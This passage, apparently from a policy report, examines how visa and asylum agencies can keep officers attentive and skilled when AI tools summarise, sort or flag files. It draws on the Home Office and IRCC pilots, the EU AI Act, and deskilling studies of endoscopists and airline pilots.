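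The meta-analysis mostly compares different studies, which differed in more than their feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished. Summaries given after a whole block of items showed no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication. Agencies therefore have little evidence on whether telling officers how they did over a month would have an effect.

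### Planted threats at airports

Airports already use planted targets on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was artificial, and the computer records how many of these images each screener finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that, under European rules, screeners at many airports who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

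Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners found 88% of the planted threats. The rate for real threats may differ, because some planted ones look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images with planted threats, about a third looked artificial or implausible, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images with a bag. The researchers worry that screeners may learn to look for signs of a fake image, which would raise their scores without making anyone safer.

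There is less published evidence on whether the system improves the detection of real threats, and no public evaluation seems to settle the question, even after years of use at many airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates were higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system may also train their staff better. In the United States the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check.

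### Planted forgeries in a document queue

The first practical question for a visa office is how many forgeries to plant. In the invented office, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged files contain a forgery. To raise the share of unflagged files with a forgery to *p*, the office would have to add (9,330*p* − 20) / (1 − *p*) forged files:

| Unflagged files with a forgery | Forged files to plant | Extra unflagged files to read |
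|---|---|---|
| 2%, as before the AI | 170 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,014 | 11% |
| 25%, as in Becker's first experiment | 3,083 | 33% |

Planting 170 files is manageable, but 2% is still a low prevalence, and officers would probably keep missing many forgeries. The experiments that improved detection used much higher shares, and planting that many files would take up a good part of the time the office hoped to save.

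A small number of planted files would be more useful for measurement. If officers found 119 of 170 planted forgeries, the invented office could estimate that they find 70% of the forgeries in unflagged files, give or take about seven points. If they found 17, it would know that unflagged files were getting almost no attention. The office could learn little about individual officers from the same 170 files, because each of 20 officers would see only eight or nine, too few to justify sending anyone for retraining.

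The estimate would hold only for the kinds of forgery in the planted files, and Becker's results are a reason to vary those kinds widely. An office could include altered figures, genuine documents that belong to someone else, and files in which every document looks sound but two conflict. It could also plant genuine documents with a wrong flag, to see whether officers uphold it. Forgeries of a kind nobody has thought of yet are the hardest to plant and the most likely to be missed by an AI. Forgeries discovered only after an approval would be a good source of test cases, since they got past both the AI and an officer.

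A convincing planted file takes far more work to make than an image of a gun. It needs an application form, a passport, a bank statement and a record in every database that the officer might search. Altering a real applicant's file would be simpler, but it could delay their application or leave a note about forgery on their record. Using invented applicants, or closed cases with all identifying details changed, would avoid this.

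The office must also withdraw each planted file before anyone acts on it. At an airport, the planted image disappears and the screener can still inspect the real bag. With a planted visa file, the system has to stop an approved visa before it is printed, and stop an officer who suspects a forgery before they phone a real bank, alert the police or add a name to a watch list. The simplest arrangement might be to reveal the test as soon as the officer records a decision or a request for an outside check. Someone who doesn't decide cases could keep a list of the planted files and confirm each day that none remain open.

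Officers should know that the office plants files, even if they don't know which ones. Wolfe's team had the radiologists' consent and put safeguards in place before adding cases to the hospital's workload, and Chen and Howe told their participants because nobody could deceive professional radiologists in practice. Secrecy probably wouldn't last long, since officers talk to each other.

A planted file also lets the office measure awareness. No applicant is waiting for the result, so as soon as the officer decides, the system can close the file and display SAGAT-style questions about it.

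## Evidence from public agencies

The UK Home Office has had asylum caseworkers try AI summaries on live cases, under conditions that experiments with law students can't reproduce. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that the department piloted between May and December 2024. The evaluation measured time, users' opinions and the quality of a sample of decisions, but it did not test what caseworkers knew about their cases.

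### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to more than 50 pages, and one tool used a large language model to condense it into a short summary. A second tool answered questions about an applicant's country by finding and summarising the Home Office's policy notes. Neither tool could decide a case, and users of the second tool still had to open the full note.

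| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies about 72 minutes per case without a summary and 49 with one. Most caseworkers had therefore probably not stopped reading the transcript. Some interviewees described the summary as a refresher. Only a caseworker who already knows the case can check the summary against memory, so the risk of overlooking a missing fact is probably very different for someone new to it. The Home Office did not report separate results for these two situations.

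Assessors checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. A similar proportion passed in both, and none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the summaries. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions, but it did not publish the sample size or the pass rates. Even if assessors had checked every logged case and passed 90% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way, so they could have missed a moderate decline in quality. Assessors also have to go back to the transcript to find out whether a decision overlooked something in it.

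### The summaries that specialists removed

Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected the applicants, but it also means the pilot didn't test whether caseworkers would have caught the errors.

Suppose a man says early in his interview that the police arrested him in March, and 90 questions later corrects this to May. The summary gives March. His file contains an arrest warrant dated 20 April, which looks forged because it seems to postdate the arrest. A caseworker who trusts the summary could reject a genuine document and stop believing the man.

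Without the specialists, about one summary in eleven would have been faulty. That figure comes from 2024 language models, and newer ones would probably do better. But because of the low-prevalence effect, a better summariser's remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to catch. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time. An agency would have to subtract that time if it kept the specialists, and would be running a system the pilot did not test if it dismissed them.

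The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some interviewees said they saved little time as a result, and a caseworker who doubted the March date would have had to search the whole transcript for it. The court assistant in Los Angeles, by contrast, linked its quotes to the original pages.

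The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries to examine over-reliance. None felt that a summary had influenced or could influence their decision, because the tool doesn't replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence, since users who never saw a fact can't report how missing it affected their decision.

The survey results suggest some caution among users. Of the 26 people who answered after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Only six people answered after the second phase, too few for the Home Office to use.

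Users of the search tool were more confident in its accuracy, but just over half wanted to keep it. The Home Office had limited the tool's functions to avoid over-reliance, and three quarters of respondents said it could do more. An agency that designs its tools to keep officers aware of the case may have to accept some dissatisfaction of this kind.

The Home Office chose the offices for both pilots based on availability, and participants logged their own times. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before any full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards. It could test whether caseworkers catch errors by giving them the faulty summaries in closed cases, where a wrong answer would harm nobody.

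### How Canada sorts visa applications

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has used machine learning to sort visitor-visa applications since 2018, first for China and India and since January 2022 for all countries. Many of its other tools contain no machine learning at all, and the department gives officers different information about each:

| Tool | Source of its rules | What the deciding officer receives |
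|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from abroad | Officers and machine learning | No explanation of the rules or the system's analysis |
| Work permits from inside Canada | Officers only | A spreadsheet with the triage group and key facts |
| Fraud-pattern tool | Machine learning | The results of any document checks |
| Chinook | None | A spreadsheet with application data |

For visitor visas, officer-written rules first remove complex applications, according to Bellissimo Law Group's brief to a parliamentary committee. The system then sorts the rest into three levels of complexity. As with applications to extend a stay, it approves eligibility for the routine ones, and an officer decides admissibility (the security and criminal checks) and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the system's finding on eligibility. An officer fully assesses all other applications.

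Machine learning produces some of the sorting rules from patterns in past applications, such as how likely an officer was to approve a similar one. These rules have an if-then form that people can read, and IRCC has lawyers, policy staff and officers review them before use. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, describes a peer review in which Canada's National Research Council praised this transparency but recommended trying more complex models. IRCC kept the simpler ones because they were easier to explain.

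Officers don't benefit directly from this transparency. According to the official assessment that Das and colleagues analysed, officers don't learn the rules or see the system's analysis. This is meant to keep the system from influencing their judgement, and the experiments in which verdicts were visible support IRCC on that point.

But hiding the analysis also has a drawback. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives some applicants who received a Canadian visa in the previous ten years as an example of routine cases. If the accounts clerk were in that group, an officer would not know whether her earlier visa or her bank statement had counted in her favour. A visa obtained with a false salary letter could also make the applicant's next application look routine.

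### Telling officers that a group means nothing

The work permit tools use rules that IRCC staff wrote, with no AI, but they could influence officers more directly because officers can see the results. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a spreadsheet that lists each application's triage group beside facts from the file, so that officers don't have to search for them. Officers must still review all relevant documents. Their training tells them to ignore the group, and the user manual says that the groups provide "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level".

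The same assessment lists known admissibility concerns among the sorting criteria, so that difficult applications go straight to officers with the right expertise. An application in a complex group is therefore more likely to have such a concern than one in a routine group. An officer who handles hundreds of files will probably notice this pattern, and an instruction in the manual not to use the information can't remove it. When Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore labels on pairs of faces, the labels still influenced them.

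A more accurate instruction might explain to officers what the group is based on and why it doesn't settle the case. IRCC's training already does something similar for its automated tools in general. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), officers learn that an application that isn't automatically approved does not have to be refused. The opposite mistake, assuming that an automatically approved application contains nothing worth noticing, deserves the same attention.

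The fraud-pattern tool avoids the problem by keeping its flags away from deciding officers. Separate risk assessment units review its output and decide whether to check documents with the issuer. The government told Parliament in 2023 that officers receive only the results of these checks (openparliament.ca). An officer who reads that a bank has confirmed a statement learns a fact about the case instead of an unverified suspicion.

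However, the tool learns from applications in which officers have already confirmed fraud, so it has no examples of the types of forgery they have never detected. Officers therefore still need to look for problems in applications that nobody selected for a check.

The US Department of Homeland Security has listed Asylum Text Analytics in its public inventory of AI uses. The tool searches the written statements in asylum applications for wording that recurs in other applications, a possible sign of copied stories. Two applicants may also share wording because the same interpreter helped them. A match gives an officer something to investigate, but the officer has to understand how the statements came about before treating it as fraud.

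IRCC doesn't allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT for individual immigration decisions. In early 2026 it launched an internal chatbot that can summarise and analyse text, which it describes as an aid to daily work that doesn't replace professional judgement. IRCC's tools for officers also create short notes with basic information about each applicant. These notes are simpler than the Home Office's summaries of whole interviews, but an officer can rely on them too.

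### Checks on automatic approvals

IRCC has officers fully review a percentage of the visitor-visa applications that its system would approve for eligibility. For work permits, it monitors whether officers reach the same positive findings as the rule-based tools. These checks matter because an applicant who is wrongly approved has no reason to complain.

The size of the sample determines how much such a check can show. If officers reviewed 300 randomly chosen approvals and agreed with all of them, the department could be about 95% confident that they would disagree with fewer than 1% of all approvals. Among 100,000 approvals, that could still mean almost 1,000 mistakes. A larger sample would narrow the range but take more of the time that automation saves. IRCC found that the system made eligibility assessments of simple applications 87% faster, so the department has some time for these checks.

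An officer and the system can also agree and both be wrong. The machine-learned rules come from officers' past decisions, so if officers have always overlooked a certain kind of false employment letter, the system may learn to approve applications that contain it. A reviewing officer who overlooks it too will agree with the system. To find the error, someone would have to phone the employers in a random sample of cases, including those where nothing looked wrong.

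The review would be most useful if the officer didn't know that the system had approved the application. An officer who knew might look less carefully and agree partly because the system had. Even a well-designed review of this kind tests the tool and doesn't show what officers understand about the applications that arrive with eligibility already approved.

### Refusals as applicants see them

Das and colleagues compared the official documents on the visitor-visa system with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. The official assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a written explanation. It rates the system's effect on people's rights as little or none, partly because only officers can refuse an application.

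Posts specifically about visitor visas made up about 5% of the collection. Their writers often tried to work out what the department wanted, such as how much money was enough. One described a friend who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours and was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel.

That story is second-hand, and nothing in it shows that software played a part in the refusal. It does show that a standard reason reveals little about how aware an officer was of the case. An officer could have chosen the phrase after studying the whole file and finding a serious problem, or after glancing at one figure without noticing that the man was only changing planes. Lawyers have raised similar concerns about Chinook, which officers also use to prepare their reasons. Das and colleagues recount critics' arguments that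 officers sometimes relied on condensed information and that refusals had little connection with the evidence applicants had sent.

Neither the documents nor the posts contain evidence from officers. The study therefore provides much stronger support for the complaint that applicants can't see how the system works than for any conclusion about how it affects officers. It also can't show how common the applicants' experiences are, since people who got their visas quickly have less reason to post.

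### Advice to Dutch civil servants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three survey experiments on how people in the Netherlands respond to algorithmic advice in public decisions. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the last were civil servants. Participants read invented cases about evaluating teachers and received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction.

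In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias, by which they meant deferring more to an algorithm than to an equivalent human adviser. This doesn't rule out automation bias in the broader sense, since people could trust both advisers too much.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This suggests that visa officers could follow flags, whether correct or incorrect, more often for some nationalities than for others, even if the AI made the same number of errors for each.

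The civil servants did not show this tendency. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used an algorithm that discriminated against some of them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the scandal. But civil servants may differ from the public in other ways, and the experiments did not separate these explanations.

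The participants made choices in a survey, without a queue or a real person's file. The results show whether people followed advice, but not whether the civil servants who rejected it understood the case better or had simply become wary of algorithms.

### Reviewing cases without flags

Audits of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a US food assistance program, can be used to estimate what an agency gains by checking more than what was flagged. Each month, auditors draw a random sample of SNAP households, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. This produces a record of errors missed in the first review, which visa offices rarely have.

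Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used these audits for a simulation. No agency ran the system, and no language model read a file. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of their benefit costs if payment errors reach 6% of benefits. The simulation therefore compared three ways of checking cases before payment:

- A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff check selected parts of the riskiest ones.
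- An AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, and staff check only the flags.
- Staff check all the flags first and then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the first method brought 25 below the threshold, the second 19 and the third 26. Adding a search of unflagged cases therefore brought seven more jurisdictions below the threshold than using flags alone. In the typical jurisdiction, the first method took about seven times as much staff time as the third.

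Flags alone fell short because some errors leave no trace in the documents. An AI can compare a payslip with the wages a caseworker entered, but it can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned. If the AI could detect only the more obvious kinds of error, such as wrong calculations, flags alone would rescue 14 jurisdictions, while the combined method would still rescue 25.

The simulation's assumptions explain much of the cost advantage. The AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and 80% of its flags are correct. Checking a flag takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, so an hour of checks fixes 7.7 errors on average. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour would correct only three parts even if every part contained an error. Chohlas-Wood varied these figures and usually got the same ranking,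 but he acknowledges that nobody has shown how reliably AI can find SNAP errors.

The simulation also keeps the staff's chance of finding an error in an unflagged case at 50%, however many cases they have searched without finding anything. Real reviewers would probably become less attentive. In the invented visa office, inattention did the most harm when the AI was failing. The simulation shows what reviewing unflagged cases could add if people did it attentively, but not how to keep them attentive.

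Staff in the District of Columbia had to remove about 57% of the error dollars but removed 55%, partly because they checked only the flags in flagged cases. An agency might therefore also set aside some time to search flagged files for unflagged errors, although the simulation did not test that.

The simulation supports reading the unflagged files with the highest risk. A random sample would find fewer errors per hour, but it would let the agency estimate how many errors it is missing and notice when the AI gets worse. An agency could split its time between the two methods. The random sample would also include applicants rated safe by the risk model, who would otherwise never get a second look.

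### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it automatically or too much. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

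These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include migration, asylum and border control. The Act doesn't bind the British or Canadian authorities in their own immigration systems.

Annex III treats different parts of the accounts clerk's application differently:

| What the AI does | How the Act treats it |
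|---|---|
| Verifies a travel document at the border | Excluded from the high-risk entry on identifying people in migration and border control |
| Confirms that a traveller matches her passport photo | Excluded from the entry on remote biometric identification if this is its only purpose |
| Assesses the reliability of her salary letter | High-risk, as help with examining a visa application |
| Estimates the risk that she will overstay | High-risk, as an assessment of the risk of irregular migration |

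The exclusion for travel documents applies only to the entry on detecting, recognising or identifying people. A separate entry covers systems that help authorities examine applications for visas, asylum or residence permits, including assessments of the reliability of evidence. An AI that checks a passport as part of a visa application might fall under that entry, but the wording leaves this unclear.

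Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. A provider might argue that a summariser only prepares for one. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, but a tool that condenses an interview transcript may not profile anyone. The argument for exempting summarisers still seems weak wherever officers are likely to read summaries in place of the source, because the faulty summary with the wrong arrest date could affect the outcome as much as a flag would.

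Article 14 would still leave much to the agency. It calls for awareness of automation bias, which is different from awareness of a case. An officer could describe the bias perfectly and still not know that the clerk had been in Jordan. Warnings alone had mixed results in the mammogram and face-matching experiments. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors officers must catch and doesn't require agencies to test whether officers understand their files. The requirement that officers be able to interpret the output correctly comes closest to requiring that understanding, and an agency could reasonably use it to justify showing which pages the AI failed to read.

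## Loss of unaided skill over time

The EU AI Act requires agencies to appoint competent overseers. But as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, it doesn't specify how overseers stay competent once an AI does the routine work. An officer who could recognise an altered bank statement when the AI was introduced may have lost that skill two years later. The closest evidence on whether this happens comes from doctors and airline pilots.

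### Three reasons for one missed forgery

Suppose an officer approves a file with a forged bank statement that the AI did not flag. Perhaps the officer never opened the statement. Perhaps they opened it, noticed a digit out of line, and let it pass because there was no flag. Or they studied it carefully and no longer knew what a genuine statement from that bank looks like. Gan and Gan treat these as separate problems, and an agency would need a different test for each:

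| What went wrong | How to test for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The officer did not follow this case | Close the pre-processed file and ask what was in it | Time to read the sources, and a display that shows what the AI could not read |
| The officer deferred to the AI | Compare decisions on similar files with and without the AI's output, including files it got wrong | Recording the facts before any flags appear |
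| The officer can no longer do the check | Give new files with known answers, no AI output and plenty of time | Practice and training with feedback |

An officer who only skipped the statement will pass the last of these tests, so an officer who passes probably hasn't lost the skill. A failure is harder to interpret, because the officer may never have had the skill. The Sydney passport officers, for example, were about as accurate as students at matching faces, and they may never have been better. To show a loss, the agency needs a score from before it started using the AI.

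The wrong remedy can waste a lot of effort. A forgery course won't help an officer who doesn't open the documents, and extra reading time won't help one who can't tell a good statement from a bad one. These failures can also make each other worse. In the face-matching experiments, people switched to the algorithm's answer mostly when they were unsure of their own, so an officer whose skill is fading will probably defer to the AI more.

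### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on.

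The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, about three points lower than the doctors' rate before the AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant. A manager who compared those days only with the days when the AI was off would have credited it with a gain of about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group may have been weakened by using it at other times. An agency that evaluates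 its AI by switching it off for some files could overstate the benefit for the same reason.

### Why the fall may not be lost skill

The schedule was random only after the AI was introduced. The date of introduction was not, so the before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried.

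Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those early figures were partly luck. However, the later patients included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter to the journal, cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less over the image when an AI was on, and worry that doctors wait for the AI's marks. A doctor who keeps that habit on a day without the AI will miss growths they could recognise if they looked at them. That would be closer to not following the case than to being unable to check it. The study that found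 the fall has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to tell a change in habits from a loss of skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, object to treating every such change as a loss. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, which the letter calls skill reallocation. In their view this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

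In document work, few people would mind if officers became slower at typing bank balances into a form, but it would matter a great deal if they could no longer see that a balance makes no sense. Both skills might fade for the same reason.

### A trial that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial has since given a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without an AI, then with one, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a less well-tested measure than the adenoma rate:

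| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A decline that occurs only while people alternate between working with and without the AI could explain both results, and it would look more like a habit than a lost skill.

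But the AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The margin of error for this group also allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice during the trial, which lasted years for some of them, and this could hide a loss. The medical evidence therefore gives agencies a reason to measure officers' unaided performance, but not a reliable estimate of how far it will fall.

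### What airline pilots had kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though few regularly practised without any automation.

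The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must break off a landing, and 6 then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a recorded error. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the automation has to build and keep updating a picture of where the aircraft is, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". In Endsley's terms, the pilots were out of practice at acquiring situation awareness.

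The researchers also secretly introduced a fault into the pilot's altimeter and disabled the system that would have warned about it. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the other 11. An officer who notices that a salary looks high but doesn't open the bank statement to check it makes a similar mistake.

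The pilots were tested only once, with no record of how well they had navigated years earlier, so the test cannot prove that they got worse. Forgetting is still plausible, since all 16 said they had once had considerable training in this kind of navigation and none still practised it. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to do the mental work.

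How pilots used the automation may matter as well. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, and wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. The researchers infer that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their skills better. But people who find it hard to concentrate may fly worse with or without a computer, and 16 pilots are too few to rule much out. If the researchers are right, an officer who works through the documents behind each flag gets some practice even with the AI on.

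In a visa office, the equivalent of hand-eye skill might be checking a passport under a lamp, and the equivalent of navigation might be working out what a salary gap means and which enquiry would settle it. If the pattern carries over, the second skill would fade first. An agency is also less likely to test it, because a forgery course with specimen passports is much easier to arrange.

### Why a better AI can leave weaker people

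Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that has both an automated checker and people who can check without it. Every percentage below comes from that model or its formula, using parameters they chose for illustration, and is not a measured failure rate.

The model uses sensitivity, as in signal detection theory, and assumes that evidence from different sources adds up when sensitivity is squared:

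sensitivity² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The 0.25 represents what people can see without special training. The checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16 while it works, depending on its quality, and nothing when it fails. People wrongly reject 5% of sound items throughout, so the share of errors they detect is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of (sensitivity − 1.645).

The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. Skill shrinks by 15% each period unless something replaces it. The organisation knows this, bears the full harm of every missed error, and minimises the total expected cost of upkeep and harm. After a long spell in which the checker has worked, the model gives these results:

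| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

While the best checker works, squared sensitivity is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so sensitivity is 4.09 and detection is 99.3%. When the checker fails, squared sensitivity falls to 0.73 and sensitivity to 0.85, and people find 21.5% of errors. People with no special training would find 12.6%.

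The formula also shows why the organisation lets skill decline. The better its checker, the less it gains on working days from spending money on skill. With the best checker, keeping its people at a skill of 5.12 would raise detection on those days from 99.3% to 99.9%, which is hardly worth the cost. With the weakest checker, letting skill fall from 5.12 to 0.48 would cut detection from 86.8% to 53%.

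Nobody in this model is careless, and the best checker is still the best choice overall. Averaged over good and bad periods, an organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An agency may want to give failures more weight than they have in this average, for example because forgers could learn that the AI is down.

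An organisation has even less incentive to maintain unaided skill if it bears only part of the harm from missed errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects only 23% of errors when the checker fails, rather than 50%. A visa office that rarely hears about the forgeries it approved may be in this position.

### Where the model fits an office badly

The result depends on human skill adding information even when the checker is working. If skill mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable. The result also depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. An AI that makes expert interpretation more useful, perhaps by putting the right two pages side by side, could have the opposite effect.

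In the illustration, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for long periods, which would be very poor reliability for office software. If it failed less often, the organisation would have even less reason to pay for skill.

A more serious difference is that the organisation in the model knows at once when its checker has failed and starts rebuilding, whereas nobody in the invented visa office was told when the AI got worse. The recovery in the last column of the table can't begin until somebody notices. The model also leaves out situation awareness and automation bias, so a real officer with excellent skills could still miss a forgery by not opening the file.

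An office could partly make up for weak skills by becoming more suspicious. If people wrongly reject 20% of sound items instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure. But in an office with 9,800 genuine files, that means suspecting 1,960 honest applicants instead of 490.

### Practice by regulation

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

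Counting practice is easier than making sure it covers the right skill. Three landings give a pilot little practice at navigating without the computer, which Casner's pilots struggled to do. The pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the instrument failures than those who didn't, possibly because the training used only a few familiar faults.

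An organization can also easily recommend practice and never check that it happens. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots were doing so.

### What a rule for document officers could contain

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the standard. A visa office might try something like this, with numbers that are only a starting point:

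| Part of the rule | Possible version |
|---|---|
| Unaided review | 5% of each officer's files, chosen at random |
| Annual test | 50 forged and 50 genuine files without any AI output |
| Minimum standard | Find at least 30 of the 50 forgeries and wrongly suspect no more than 5 genuine files |
| Supervised return | A colleague checks the officer's unaided files until the officer passes a new test |

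For unaided review, the software would have to hide everything the AI produced, including its choice of queue, until the officer records a decision. The office should also allow more time for these files, or officers with a quota will rush them. The extra time looks manageable. In the Home Office pilot, a summary saved 23 minutes per case, so reviewing one case in 20 without a summary would add an average of a little over a minute per case across all cases.

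The unaided files would keep officers used to reading but give them little practice at finding forgeries. An officer who handles 45 files a day would review about 135 unaided files in a quarter. If 2% of files contain a forgery, about three of those would. The office therefore also needs a test with known forgeries, and probably practice files with planted ones between tests.

The office should base the minimum standard on the share of forgeries it needs officers to find when the AI fails. Suppose that is 70%, the rate in the invented office before it had an AI. The pass mark has to be lower than 70% because luck strongly affects scores on a test with only 50 forgeries. If officers must find 30 of the 50, one who usually finds 70% would fail about one time in 20, while one who has slipped to 50% would pass about one time in ten. The limit on false suspicions would fail a few more good officers,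 but without it anyone could pass by calling every file forged. At ten minutes a file, the test takes about 17 hours, which the office could spread over the year.

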